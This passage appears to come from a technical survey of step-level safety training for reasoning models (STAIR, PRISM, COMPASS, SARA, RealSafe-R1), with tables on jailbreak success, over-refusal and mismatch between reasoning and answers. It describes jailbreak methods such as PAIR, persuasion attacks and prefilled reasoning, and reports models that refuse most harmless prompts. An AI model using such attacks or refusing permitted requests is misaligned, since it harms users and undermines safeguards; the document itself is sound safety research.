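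Before the search, Li and colleagues trained the model on about 6,000 traces, half for unsafe prompts and half for harmless ones. They then ran the search on 1,500 harmful and 500 harmless prompts, sampling three alternatives at each step. GPT-4o scored the steps from 1 to 5 for safety, with different criteria for each of the four stages. For harmless prompts, it scored how well each step matched a reference trace. PRISM passes the helpfulness scores back to earlier steps but applies each safety score only to its own step.

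Li and colleagues argue that a step which reads the situation correctly shouldn't lose value because a later one goes wrong. For example, Step A of the con-man trace is true, but the single scam text lowers the step's value from 1.5, the average of the other three rollouts, to 0.375.

I think this objection is only partly right. STAIR compares alternative steps after the same partial trace, so a later failure counts against a step only if it happens more often after that step than after the alternative. If two openings lead to the scam text equally often, and their other answers are equally good, they will get the same value given enough rollouts. With only a few rollouts, one of them can easily get a lower value by chance. Scoring each step separately avoids this problem, but a judge could miss the danger in the advice about exact wording.

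To test their choice, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2-VL in four ways. The first two result columns show how often attacks succeeded, so lower is better, and the last shows a general ability score:

| Training | Jailbreak prompts | Harm across several images | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written traces only | 13.2% | 30.1% | 38.5 |
| Plus step pairs without a tree search | 7.8% | 6.9% | 33.0 |
| Plus tree search, safety scores passed back | 5.1% | 11.0% | 43.1 |
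| Plus tree search, safety scores kept on their own steps | 0.38% | 6.0% | 48.9 |

Keeping the safety scores local did better on all three measures. On the multi-image test, passing them back to earlier steps did worse than using no tree. However, the third row passes back a judge's scores for individual steps, whereas STAIR passes back the model's own rating of the final answer. The experiment shows that passing back step scores is a bad idea, but it doesn't settle whether passing back answer scores is.

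Li and colleagues also trained their own version of STAIR on the same 1,000 examples as a small version of PRISM. Attacks on the harder multi-image test succeeded 33.19% of the time against their STAIR model and 13.00% against PRISM, compared with 78.02% for the untrained model. The two trained models scored similarly on a test of general ability, at 41.4 and 42.9. PRISM also had a separate step for describing the image and was designed for combined threats, while STAIR was designed for text. The gap therefore can't be attributed to how the two methods assign safety rewards.

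PRISM's scoring criteria may partly undermine its own principle. On an unsafe question, the image-description step gets the lowest score, 1, if it describes the image. Yet for a combined threat, the model often has to read the image before it can find the harm. In a published example, a user shows the trained model some graffiti and an ancient temple and asks how to create the art on the structure. The model finds no policy violation in the first step, describes both images in the second, recognises the damage to the temple in the third, and then refuses. Read literally, the criteria would give the second step a 1, although the third step depends on it. The actual score would depend on whether GPT-4o judged the question by its text alone or by the text and images together.

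Li and colleagues checked whether the preferences were peculiar to GPT-4o by comparing it with GPT-4o-mini, Qwen3-VL and Gemini-2.5. Any two of the four judges agreed on the better step in at least 88.5% of step pairs. This is reassuring, but the search had selected pairs with a clear difference in score, so close calls were probably rare. The judges also worked from human labels of the prompts' safety categories, which makes agreement easier. The figure doesn't measure how often people would agree with the judges about a step.

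*VisuoAlign* (Li, Zhao and Liu, 2025) instead searches over changes to the prompt, such as inserting a safety check partway through the reasoning. The reward is a weighted sum of safety and fidelity to the task, and the search produced 10,000 complete traces for training. When random sampling replaced the search, the jailbreak success rate on one benchmark rose from 0.33 to 0.55. These results are hard to interpret. For the untrained models, the jailbreak rate and the reported safety rate add up to exactly 1, as they would if each attack either succeeded or failed. For VisuoAlign on the same benchmark, they add up to 1.25 (0.33 and 0.92). A weighted sum also lacks STAIR's guarantee, because with the wrong weights a faithful but unsafe answer can score higher than a refusal.

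### Self-grading

STAIR uses the model it trains to rate the answers as well, to avoid the cost of an outside judge. Zhang and colleagues argue that the ratings are more reliable when the model reasons before giving them.

The rater is given the user's request and the final answer but not the trace, so the model's justification about what crime readers dislike can't influence its label. But the request still contains the story about the novel, which misled the model. The formula gives detailed answers the largest rewards and penalties, so if the rater labels the complete scam text safe, the reward changes from −3, the lowest possible, to 3, the highest.

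Occasional rating errors do limited damage. A step that always leads to the scam text scores higher than one that always leads to refusal only if the rater mislabels more than two thirds of the scam answers. But if a jailbreak makes the rater mislabel every answer, more rollouts won't help.

The self-ratings must be fairly accurate overall, because the trained models became safer on jailbreak tests that GPT-4o graded. They could still be inaccurate for particular kinds of request. Comparing them with human labels for each type of attack would show where they are wrong.

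PRISM reduces the problem by using an outside judge and human labels for each prompt's safety category. But this limits it to prompts that already have such labels, while STAIR needs only the prompts.

### The yes-or-no safety rating

The reward formula accepts any safety score between −1 and 1, but the rater gives only −1 or 1, so a barely safe answer counts as fully safe. Suppose the scene includes part of the scam message, enough to worry a careful reader but not enough to use. With $H = 0.5$, the answer earns 2.5 if the rater labels it safe and −2.5 if it doesn't. A graded score of $S = 0.1$ would give it 0.25, less than a curt refusal earns, which is a more sensible result for a borderline answer.

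The helpfulness rating partly makes up for this. A vague scam text gets a reward between −3 and −1, so the reward depends on how usable the harmful content is, but not on the kind of harm. Full instructions for sneaking into a cinema and for poisoning someone both get −3 if the model rates them unsafe and fully helpful.

### Cost and noise

STAIR runs three rounds, each with at least 10,000 prompts and 200 iterations per prompt, which comes to at least two million iterations per round. The model also has to rate the answers for safety and helpfulness, and it writes out its reasoning each time.

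Even so, many steps get very few rollouts. With four alternatives at every point, a tree five steps deep has 1,364 possible nodes, far more than 200 iterations can cover. Steps near the edge of the tree, including those the search fills in at the end, may get only one rollout. The thresholds for choosing pairs don't account for how many rollouts each value is based on. Two equally good steps could therefore form a pair with values of 2.5 and −3 because a single rollout from one of them happened to end badly.

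UCB1 doesn't always correct such accidents, because its exploration constant of 1.5 is small for rewards that can differ by 6. If a step's first rollout earns −3, its score after 200 visits to the previous step is only about 0.45. An alternative that always leads to a curt refusal never scores below 1, so the search will keep choosing it, and the unlucky step will keep the value from its single rollout.

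PRISM's trees are much smaller. With three alternatives at each of four steps, a tree has at most 120 nodes, so a limit of 200 iterations can cover all of it. The main expense is instead the judge, GPT-4o, since scoring every node for 2,000 prompts could take up to 240,000 calls. Li and colleagues obtained 10,000 preference pairs from these scores.

### Values that belong to one model

A step's value in STAIR depends on how the current model would continue from it. If, after a round of training, the model refused every time it wrote step A, A's value would rise from 0.375 to 1 even though its text stayed the same. The pair that labelled B as better would then be out of date. STAIR therefore builds new trees with the newly trained model in each of its three rounds, which is one reason it takes so much compute. PRISM's safety scores don't go out of date in the same way, because they depend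 on the step's text and not on what the model writes next.

The search also produces little training data from prompts that the current model always gets right or always gets wrong. If all four alternatives lead to the same refusal, their values are equal and there is no pair to train on. If all four lead to the scam text, no step scores high enough to be the better half of a pair. STAIR's labels come from the prompts in between, where the model sometimes refuses and sometimes complies. This may be why Zhang and colleagues left jailbreak prompts out of the first round, then added 1,000 in the second and 2,000 in the third. A jailbreak that works every time produces no step labels until other training has taught the model to refuse it at least occasionally.

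## Training on pairs of better and worse steps

STAIR trains its models on pairs of siblings, the alternative next steps in its search trees. If the better sibling has value $v_w$ and the worse one $v_l$, the two thresholds for keeping a pair are

$$v_w - v_l > v_0 \quad \text{and} \quad v_w > v_1$$

The minimum gap $v_0$ removes near-ties, and the minimum value $v_1$ keeps training from promoting a bad step just because its sibling was worse. If the thresholds were 0.5 and 0.8, for example, steps A and B from the con-man example (values 0.375 and 1) would form a pair with B as the winner. Siblings with values of −1 and −3 would not form a pair, because even the better one leads to unsafe answers.

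Zhang and colleagues adjust both thresholds until they have the amount of data they want, so the standard for a good pair depends partly on how many clear contrasts the search finds.

The approach comes from work on mathematics and common-sense questions. Xie, Goyal and colleagues (2024), in *Monte Carlo Tree Search Boosts Reasoning via Iterative Preference Learning*, paired the siblings with the highest and lowest values at each depth of the tree. They also allowed for wrong labels, using the number of visits to each step:

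$$\alpha = \frac{1}{N_w/N_l + 1}$$

If the search visited the winner 16 times and the loser 4 times, $\alpha$ is 0.2, and the loss weights the label by 0.8 and its reverse by 0.2. STAIR's loss does not include this weighting.

### The loss, term by term

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs without first fitting a separate reward model. It normally compares two complete responses to a prompt. The step-level version compares two next steps:

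$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(z_w \mid x, s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z_w \mid x, s)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(z_l \mid x, s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z_l \mid x, s)}\right)$$

- $x$ is the user's prompt and $s$ is the partial trace that both steps continue.
- $z_w$ and $z_l$ are the better and worse steps.
- $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model in training gives to the text of a step.
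- $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability from a frozen copy of the model, taken at the start of the round.
- $\beta$ sets how strongly a change in these probabilities affects the loss. Zhang and colleagues tried 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4.
- $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

Each fraction is the factor by which training has changed a step's probability. When a round begins, the model and its copy are identical, so both fractions are 1, the large bracket is 0 and the loss is $-\log 0.5$, or about 0.69. Suppose training then makes step B 148 times more likely and step A 148 times less likely. The natural logarithm of 148 is about 5, so with $\beta = 0.1$ the bracket becomes $0.1 \times (5 + 5) = 1$ and the loss falls to 0.31. Small changes to each token (the word fragments a model writes one at a time) can produce a factor this large, since a 50-token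 step becomes 148 times more likely if each token becomes about 10% more likely.

The training signal from a pair weakens as the bracketed term grows. In this example, the signal falls from $0.5\beta$ to $0.27\beta$, so pairs the model has already learned affect training less.

The step values don't appear in the loss, so once a pair has passed the thresholds, values of 1 and 0.375 have the same effect as values of 2.5 and −3. The loss also depends only on the difference between the two log ratios. If B became $e^2$ times less likely and A became $e^{12}$ times less likely, the bracket would still be 1, although the model would write B, the better step, less often than before. STAIR adds an ordinary imitation loss with a weight of 0.2 to preserve the reasoning format. If that loss covers the better steps, it should also limit this drop in their likelihood.

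The partial trace $s$ is only context, so the loss doesn't directly reward or penalise the steps in it. The same is true of an opening shared by two whole traces, because its probability cancels out of the difference. The main advantage of step pairs is that they stop at the end of the step where the traces diverge, whereas a whole-trace pair also promotes or discourages every later step, including any sound reasoning in the losing trace.

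### STAIR's results over three rounds

The main safety test used harmful requests from StrongReject with two kinds of jailbreak. In PAIR, an attacking model keeps rewriting the request until it works, and PAP-Misrepresentation uses deceptive persuasion. GPT-4o graded how willing and able the model was to help, and the score is 1 minus that grade, so 1 is best. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to GPT-4's on ordinary requests.

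| Stage | Llama-3.1-8B, StrongReject | Llama-3.1-8B, AlpacaEval | Qwen-2-7B, StrongReject | Qwen-2-7B, AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.4054 | 25.55% | 0.3808 | 20.06% |
| Warm-up | 0.6536 | 31.21% | 0.7356 | 20.31% |
| Round 1 | 0.6955 | 34.48% | 0.7606 | 23.29% |
| Round 2 | 0.7973 | 36.24% | 0.8137 | 24.86% |
| Round 3 | 0.8798 | 38.66% | 0.8486 | 26.31% |

Both models became much harder to jailbreak. Llama's accuracy on the GSM8K word problems rose from 85.60% to 87.64%, while Qwen's fell from 87.49% to 85.75%. Llama's final score of 0.8798 is the average of 0.9677 under PAP and 0.7919 under PAIR, the stronger attack, which still elicits some harmful answers.

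The warm-up, in which the models only imitated traces from GPT-4o, produced 52% of Llama's total gain on StrongReject and 76% of Qwen's. Prompting the untrained models to reason step by step didn't help (0.3790 for Llama and 0.3792 for Qwen), so the benefit came from the examples, not merely from writing out steps. Ordinary DPO on complete answers without reasoning gave Llama a score of 0.5054 and cut its AlpacaEval result to 15.26%. SACPO, a two-stage form of DPO that trades off safety and helpfulness, reached 0.7264, higher than STAIR's first round but well below its third.

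### The contribution of step-level pairs

To isolate the effect of steps, Zhang and colleagues trained the warmed-up Llama model on whole traces from the same search trees, using as many samples as in the first round. Training on whole-trace pairs gave a StrongReject score of 0.6663, compared with 0.6955 for step pairs. Training the model only to imitate good whole traces lowered the score to 0.6222.

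They ran another control in which the model trained on data from all the prompts in a single round. It scored 0.7342. Together, these results divide Llama's improvement into five parts:

| Change | Gain on StrongReject |
|---|---|
| Warm-up instead of the base model | 0.248 |
| One round of whole-trace pairs after the warm-up | 0.013 |
| Step pairs instead of whole-trace pairs | 0.029 |
| All the prompts in one round instead of the first round's prompts | 0.039 |
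| Three rounds instead of one | 0.146 |

Step pairs raised the benefit of the first round from 0.013 to 0.042, but this difference of 0.029 is only 6% of the total improvement. Running three rounds instead of one contributed five times as much. The step-level effect was also small in Math-Shepherd, where scoring steps added about two percentage points over scoring outcomes.

The tables give no error bars, and the 0.029 difference could be largely noise. StrongReject has 313 requests, so two jailbreaks produce 626 responses. If these were independent, the standard error of the difference between two models scoring about 0.68 could be as large as 0.026. Testing both models on the same requests should reduce the error, but two jailbreaks of one request aren't independent, and results would also vary somewhat between training runs. Training on step pairs also gave slightly better results on the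 other three tests in this comparison, which makes a real benefit more likely. One of those differences, 94.0% against 92.5% on XSTest, is three prompts out of 200.

The comparison may also underestimate the benefit of step pairs, because it covers only the first round. Better steps in one round could lead to better search trees in the next. Running all three rounds with whole-trace pairs would test this, but Zhang and colleagues don't report such a run.

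The effect of repeated rounds is larger and so easier to believe, but its cause is uncertain. Zhang and colleagues attribute it to better data from the improved model. A safer model can also produce useful pairs from jailbreaks that used to work every time. Another possible cause is that each round uses a new frozen copy of the model as its reference, which lets the model move further from its starting point than one round would. Training three times as long on the first round's pairs didn't have the same effect. It gave 0.6745, slightly less than training on them once.

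### Refusing harmful and harmless requests

STAIR's 99% on XSTest measures only how often the model refused harmful prompts, although XSTest is best known as a test of over-refusal. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) describes XSTest as 250 harmless prompts that look unsafe and 200 contrasting prompts that really are unsafe. Zhang and colleagues used only the unsafe prompts and counted partial refusals as refusals. The model at least partly refused 198 of the 200, and a model that refused every request would score 100%.

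Their other safety tests also reward refusal. The rising AlpacaEval results suggest that the models still answer ordinary requests, but few ordinary requests sound dangerous, so the results reveal little about whether the models refuse harmless requests that do. Falling scores on InfoFlow, a test of judgement about privacy, may be a sign of over-refusal. Llama's score fell from 0.7998 after the first round to 0.7395 after the third, and Qwen's fell from 0.8646 to 0.7644 in the last round alone. Zhang and colleagues blamed over-refusal for SACPO's very low score on the same test (0.0503), but they don't explain the declines in their own models.

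The closest direct evidence concerns RealSafe-R1, the model that Dong said his group had made with STAIR's framework and that refused too often. However, *RealSafe-R1* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a much simpler method. The researchers collected harmful prompts as for STAIR, asked DeepSeek-R1 to reason about them and refuse, and kept 15,000 traces that ended in clear refusals. They then trained smaller models to imitate these traces, without a tree search or step pairs.

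Their own test on the 250 harmless XSTest prompts shows a large cost, especially for the smaller models:

| Model size | Full compliance before training | Full compliance after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 78.4% | 18.4% |
| 7 billion | 90.0% | 9.6% |
| 8 billion | 90.8% | 56.8% |
| 14 billion | 94.0% | 74.8% |
| 32 billion | 94.0% | 79.2% |

The 7-billion-parameter model fully refused 98.0% of the harmful prompts and 88.8% of the harmless ones, so it barely distinguished between them. Even the largest model refused to answer "How do I best execute a risky plan?" Zhang, Zeng and colleagues call the increase in refusals slight, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. They suggest the increase came from having no harmless prompts in the training data.

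Sun and colleagues later found the same problem in an independent test. RealSafe-R1 refused 61% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, 44% in OKTest and 89% in FalseReject. The R1 model without safety training refused 3%, 3% and 8%. The comparison doesn't include STAIR.

They also provide some support for the explanation about training data. Their own method, SAVeR², produced false-refusal rates of 42%, 36% and 65% when the training data left out harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Adding such prompts, with rewards for recognising them as safe and answering them, lowered the rates to 10%, 18% and 39%, but average safety fell from 99.0% to 96.1%.

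This leaves it unclear how often STAIR refuses harmless requests. Half of the prompts in its first round came from a general helpfulness dataset, so it probably avoids the extreme refusal rates of RealSafe-R1. But a general dataset may not contain many harmless requests that sound dangerous. Zhang and colleagues could have tested this by collecting 250 more responses per model on the harmless half of XSTest.

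### COMPASS: correcting the steps of a search agent

A search agent can look things up several times before it answers, which gives a harmful request more ways to succeed. An agent that would refuse to write the con man's message might search for how banks word their fraud alerts, and then for which security codes they send by text. Neither search looks harmful, but the agent could assemble the results into a scam. *COMPASS* (Shen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applies step-level DPO to this problem, where each step is a search query, the extraction of evidence from the results, or the final answer.

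COMPASS uses tree search to find attacks that work, whereas STAIR searches for good answers. DeepSeek-V3.2 scores intermediate steps by how well they disguise the harmful aim and how much progress they make towards it. The search follows the promising attacks for up to six rounds of retrieval. When an attack reaches a final answer, a model rates its harmfulness from 0 to 1, and the program passes this score back to the earlier steps.

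An attack counts as successful if the final answer scores at least 0.7. For each successful attack, the program finds the first step whose passed-back score is also at least 0.7 and makes a preference pair there. It makes further pairs at the next step and at the final answer, so the agent also learns to recover after a mistake. From failed attacks, it takes the first step that DeepSeek-V3.2 rated at least 0.7.

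The losing step in each pair is the agent's risky step. The winning step is a replacement that the untrained model writes when instructed to identify the danger and choose a safer action of the same type. In one example, a user wants a statement that homeless people are lazy. The agent's next query is about common stereotypes of homelessness, and the replacement query is about the causes of homelessness. COMPASS uses the same loss as STAIR. STAIR requires the winner to have a high value in the search, but COMPASS never runs rollouts from the replacement to check that it leads to a safe answer.

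The first step to cross the threshold may also not have caused the harm, because a passed-back score depends on the request and the agent as well as the step. If an agent complies with a particular jailbreak almost every time, its first query can score above 0.7 even if the query is harmless. This matters because the harmful training prompts came from WildTeaming, a set of jailbreaks, and the untrained Qwen agent gave harmful answers to 86.8% of the test prompts from the same source.

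Training used 8,000 ordinary questions and 2,000 harmful requests. The agent first imitated examples of the workflow and then trained on the step pairs. Across three sets of harmful requests, the average rate of harmful answers fell from 52.1% to 18.0% for a Qwen2.5-7B agent and from 27.3% to 14.6% for a Llama-3.1-8B agent. The Llama agent learned from data that Qwen had generated, so the pairs also helped a model that had not produced them.

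SafeSearch, an earlier method that rewards safe queries and final answers, reached 20.0% with Qwen. It used about 91,000 training examples and 175 GPU hours, compared with 22 GPU hours for COMPASS. The rates depend on the judge: COMPASS received 18.0% from GPT-4o-mini, 24.9% from Qwen3-Max and 27.8% from Claude Sonnet 4.5. All three judges ranked COMPASS ahead of SafeSearch.

Shen and colleagues also compared several ways of training the Qwen agent. Accuracy here is the average share of exactly correct answers on three sets of factual questions:

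| Training | Harmful answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (base agent) | 52.1% | 28.4% |
| Imitation of the safe actions | 12.7% | 25.5% |
| DPO on final answers only | 26.3% | 30.4% |
| COMPASS | 18.0% | 35.3% |

In COMPASS, correcting intermediate steps cut harmful answers by eight percentage points compared with correcting only final answers. This result is more striking than STAIR's 0.029, but the control is weaker. STAIR's whole-trace pairs still trained the intermediate reasoning, whereas pairs of final answers leave the agent's search queries uncorrected. Some of the eight points may also come from more data, because COMPASS can take three pairs from each successful attack and Shen and colleagues don't say whether the final-answer version had as many safety pairs.

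Imitation alone produced fewer harmful answers than COMPASS on two of the three safety tests and on average, although Shen and colleagues write that COMPASS consistently outperformed both alternatives. But imitation alone also reduced accuracy on ordinary questions to below that of the base agent. The case for step pairs in COMPASS is therefore that they offer a better balance between safety and usefulness.

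The search reduced harmful answers less than the rest of the method did. When the team replaced it with random attempts but kept the rewritten steps and DPO, the rate of harmful answers still fell from 52.1% to 28.1%. A standard tree search, without DeepSeek-V3.2's scores for intermediate steps, lowered the rate to 21.3%, and the full method lowered it to 18.0%.

Five AI safety researchers checked 48 of DeepSeek-V3.2's scores and agreed with it 85% of the time on whether a step was above the risk threshold. Most disagreements that could affect training were near the threshold. The researchers agreed that every step it scored 9 or 10 out of 10 was above the threshold, but only 70% of those it scored 7 or 8. Some of the losing steps in the training pairs may therefore have been harmless.

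If so, COMPASS could make an agent too cautious, and its tests would be unlikely to reveal this. Safe responses score well on the harmful requests, and the ordinary questions come from general-knowledge benchmarks. Neither group tests whether the agent would still help a charity worker look up common bank scams for a leaflet warning pensioners.

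## Rewarding safe reasoning during reinforcement learning

STAIR and COMPASS collect their step pairs first and train on them afterwards. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on attempts it has only just written, so the scores always concern its current behaviour. SARA (Safety-Aware Reasoning Alignment), the method of Zhou and colleagues, works this way. One update on the con-man request goes like this:

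1. The model writes four complete attempts, each with a reasoning trace and an answer.
2. Other models score each attempt, and a formula turns their scores into one reward between 0 and 1.
3. A program converts the rewards into advantages with the same formula as GRPO.
4. Training adjusts the probability of every token in an attempt according to that attempt's advantage.

Suppose the rewards are 0.95, 0.60, 0.50 and 0.05. The mean is 0.525 and the standard deviation is about 0.32, so the advantages are +1.32, +0.23, −0.08 and −1.48. The third attempt may be acceptable, but it becomes slightly less likely because its reward is below the group's mean.

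The last step has a limit built in. If $\rho$ is a token's probability now divided by its probability when the model wrote it, the token contributes

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\,0.8,\,1.28)\,A\big)$$

to the quantity that training increases, where $A$ is the attempt's advantage. The ratio starts at 1. Once a token from a good attempt has become 28% more likely, or one from a bad attempt 20% less likely, the formula gives no reason to push it further. This keeps one lucky or unlucky group from changing the model too much.

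If all four attempts at a prompt get the same reward, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from that prompt. An outcome reward gives four safe refusals the same score, even if their reasoning traces differ. A reward that also depends on the trace can score them differently, which is a good reason to use one on prompts that the model already refuses.

### Scoring a step and crediting it

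SARA's judge assesses every sentence of the trace, but the training algorithm receives only one number per attempt. Suppose that in the second attempt the model decides in its second sentence to make the message exact, then recognises the danger in its fourth. The advantage of +0.23 applies to both sentences, so training on this attempt makes both the mistake and the correction more likely.

Crediting steps individually would require a separate advantage for each one. A designer could base it on the step's own score, but then a step that helps the model recognise a danger later gets no credit. The usual alternative is to add the scores of the step and all later steps. If the model recognises the danger only in the last of three steps, the scores are 0, 0, 1 and the credits are 1, 1, 1.

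The way the scores are combined also changes what the model has reason to do. Let a step score 1 if the model has recognised the danger by then and 0 if it hasn't:

| Trace | Step scores | Sum | Mean | Minimum | Last score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early recognition | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Late recognition | 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 0 | 1 |
| Late recognition with padding | 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 0.67 | 0 | 1 |

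Summing the scores ranks the padded trace highest of the three. Crediting each step with all later scores doesn't help, because the first step of the padded trace then gets 4 and the first step of the early one gets 3. The mean ranks early recognition first, but adding three sentences of padding to the late trace still doubles its score. Padding can't raise the minimum. However, the minimum is 0 whether a trace recognises the danger late or never, so a model that has started badly gains nothing by recovering. Using only the last score gives full reward for recovery, regardless of when it happens.

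SARA's early-recognition score, $1 - k^*/N$, is 1, 0.33 and 0.67 for these traces, the same as the mean. Dividing by a fixed number instead of the trace's length would remove the benefit of padding. With 10 in place of $N$, the scores would be 1, 0.8 and 0.8.

### A proposal from 2024, tested only with answer rewards

In *Don't Command, Cultivate*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) outlined an early plan for using step rewards in safety training. They called their approach System-2 Alignment, after the psychological term for slow, deliberate thinking. They intended to train a PRM on safety traces, drawing on Math-Shepherd's automatic labels, and use its step scores in repeated rounds of reinforcement learning, but they reported no results from doing so.

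What they did test was an outcome reward. Their reward model received the user's prompt and the final answer, without the reasoning. They started from a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters and first trained it to imitate step-by-step safety analyses by GPT-4o. The test had 210 harmful prompts in elaborate disguises and 210 harmless ones that looked similar:

| Training | Harmful prompts handled safely | Harmless prompts answered |
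|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 79.0% |
| Imitation | 90.5% | 90.5% |
| Imitation, then DPO | 95.2% | 86.6% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 92.4% | 91.0% |

Reinforcement learning gave the best balance, but it improved on imitation by only four harmful prompts and one harmless one.

One example from Wang and colleagues resembles the con-man request. A user asks for a deceptive email to get an elderly person's bank details, supposedly for a course on spotting fraud. After imitation training, the model noted the risk, gave weight to the educational purpose, classified the request as allowed and wrote the email. After reinforcement learning, it wrote a shorter analysis, classified the request as disallowed and refused. The analysis itself earned no reward, so in this case at least, rewarding answers changed the reasoning too. The example illustrates why a process reward should be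 compared with an outcome reward, since some of the improvement might have occurred with the outcome reward alone.

### SARA's rule and its measure of mismatch

SARA's judge is gpt-oss-safeguard-20B, a model that classifies text according to written instructions. It applies the recognition test to one sentence at a time. To count as safety-aware, a sentence must name the harm and use it as a reason to refuse, stop or redirect. But all three examples of passing sentences in the judge's instructions are refusals to help, so the judge may miss some sentences that steer towards a safe version of the scene.

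Zhou and colleagues also wanted to measure how often a model's reasoning and its answer disagree about safety. They call their measure the deceptive safety alignment rate (DSAR):

$$\text{DSAR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}[r_i \neq s_i]$$

For attempt $i$, $s_i$ is 1 if a guard model classifies the answer as safe. Under the earlier rule, the trace's label, $r_i$, is 1 if the trace contains a safety-aware sentence or the guard model classifies the whole trace as safe. DSAR counts both unsafe reasoning before a safe answer and safe reasoning before an unsafe one. Despite its name, it requires only that the two labels disagree, not that the model intends to deceive. A low DSAR doesn't always indicate safety, because the labels also agree when a model plans the scam in its reasoning and then writes it out in its answer.

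They measured five models on StrongReject and on 500 harmful prompts from a set called SafeChain, with and without an attack in which someone else writes the beginning of the model's reasoning. The three R1 models are smaller models that DeepSeek-AI trained on R1's output. All figures are percentages:

| Model | StrongReject | StrongReject, attacked | SafeChain | SafeChain, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
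| Gemma 4 8B | 5.8 | 37.4 | 20.8 | 31.2 |
| R1-Llama 8B | 23.6 | 28.8 | 22.4 | 26.2 |
| R1-Qwen3 8B | 2.6 | 33.2 | 15.0 | 34.4 |
| R1-Qwen 14B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 20.2 | 22.0 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 0.0 | 1.6 | 5.8 | 10.8 |

The attack raised the mismatch in nine of the ten comparisons. The exception was R1-Qwen 14B on StrongReject, where the mismatch barely changed even though the attack cut the share of traces with a safety-aware sentence from 65.8% to 32.9% and the share of safe answers from 61.0% to 53.7%. DSAR should therefore be read alongside other figures, because it can miss a decline that affects both reasoning and answers.

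Three people checked 100 of R1-Qwen 14B's attempts. Their majority verdict agreed with the automatic judge's on consistency in 92 cases, and on whether the trace contained a safety-aware sentence in 93. The judge had found such a sentence in 58 of the 100 traces, so it couldn't have reached 93% agreement by always giving the same label. The reward also depends on which sentence comes first, which nobody checked.

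### SARA's reward

For a harmful prompt, the reward is

$$R = \tfrac{1}{2}\,R^{\text{cot}} R^{\text{SA}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,R^{\text{ans}}$$

$R^{\text{cot}}$ and $R^{\text{ans}}$ are a guard model's probabilities that the trace and the answer are safe, and $R^{\text{SA}}$ is the score for early recognition. With invented guard scores, these four attempts at the con-man request produce the rewards from the start of this section:

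| Attempt | $R^{\text{cot}}$ | $R^{\text{SA}}$ | $R^{\text{ans}}$ | Reward | Advantage | Advantage from answers alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises the scam at once and refuses | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 0.95 | +1.32 | +0.58 |
| Recognises it in the last of four sentences, writes a safe scene | 0.8 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.60 | +0.23 | +0.58 |
| Never mentions the risk, writes a safe scene | 0.9 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | −0.08 | +0.58 |
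| Writes the scam text | 0.3 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.05 | −1.48 | −1.73 |

An outcome reward gives the first three attempts the same score. SARA favours the immediate refusal, partly because the reward for harmful prompts does not include helpfulness. DSAR would count the third attempt's trace as safe because it accepts either recognition or harmless content, and the guard classifies the trace as harmless. The reward requires both, so the multiplication gives the third attempt's reasoning no reward.

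For harmless prompts, SARA bases the reward only on the answer. A judge rates the answer for refusal from 0 to 10, and the reward is 1 minus a tenth of the rating. A full answer with one needless caveat gets a reward of 0.9.

Training used 1,000 harmful prompts and 1,000 harmless ones that tend to provoke refusals. For half of these prompts, the team started the model's reasoning with a misleading passage so that it would practise correcting a bad start. Training the 8-billion-parameter model took about five GPU hours.

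### Comparing SARA with answer-only reward

The main baseline is RECAP, a method that rewards only final answers. Zhou and colleagues trained it on the same 2,000 prompts with the same algorithm, including the misleading openings. The attacked prompts below come from StrongReject and the ordinary ones from SafeChain:

| Model and test | Reward | Traces with recognition | Safe answers | DSAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
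| 8B, attacked | Untrained | 53.4% | 87.9% | 33.2% |
| 8B, attacked | Answer only | 57.8% | 99.4% | 29.1% |
| 8B, attacked | SARA | 75.1% | 97.4% | 14.7% |
| 8B, ordinary | Untrained | 56.6% | 79.8% | 15.0% |
| 8B, ordinary | Answer only | 71.0% | 98.8% | 3.7% |
| 8B, ordinary | SARA | 72.8% | 95.4% | 3.6% |
| 14B, attacked | Untrained | 32.9% | 53.7% | 25.6% |
| 14B, attacked | Answer only | 70.9% | 99.0% | 19.5% |
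| 14B, attacked | SARA | 77.0% | 95.9% | 15.3% |
| 14B, ordinary | Untrained | 33.8% | 64.0% | 20.2% |
| 14B, ordinary | Answer only | 75.8% | 96.6% | 4.2% |
| 14B, ordinary | SARA | 80.4% | 95.0% | 5.4% |

SARA produced more traces with recognition in all four comparisons, by a wide margin for the attacked 8B model. But the answer-only reward produced safer answers in all four. On the ordinary prompts, the 8B model gave 23 unsafe answers out of 500 after SARA and 6 after RECAP. Without an attack, rewarding only the answers had already removed most of the mismatch, and SARA did not reduce it further.

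Using the same judge for the training reward and the recognition rates could favour SARA. SARA also scored higher than RECAP under two other judges on the attacked 8B model (82.4% against 67.1%, and 72.5% against 54.3%), but which method did better on ordinary prompts depended on the judge.

SARA also made the 8B model much more willing to answer harmless questions. On one difficult over-refusal test, it answered 91.2% of the questions, compared with 67.0% after RECAP. The sentence scores probably didn't cause this gain, because SARA doesn't use them on harmless prompts and the 14B model showed no such gain (96.8% against 99.6%).

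An experiment with parts of the reward separates the effect of looking at the trace from the effect of scoring its sentences. These are results for the attacked 8B model:

| Reward | Traces with recognition | Safe answers | DSAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 57.8% | 99.4% | 29.1% |
| Guard's score for the whole trace | 64.2% | 99.4% | 15.6% |
| Early recognition only | 71.6% | 93.3% | 18.5% |
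| Full SARA reward | 75.1% | 97.4% | 14.7% |

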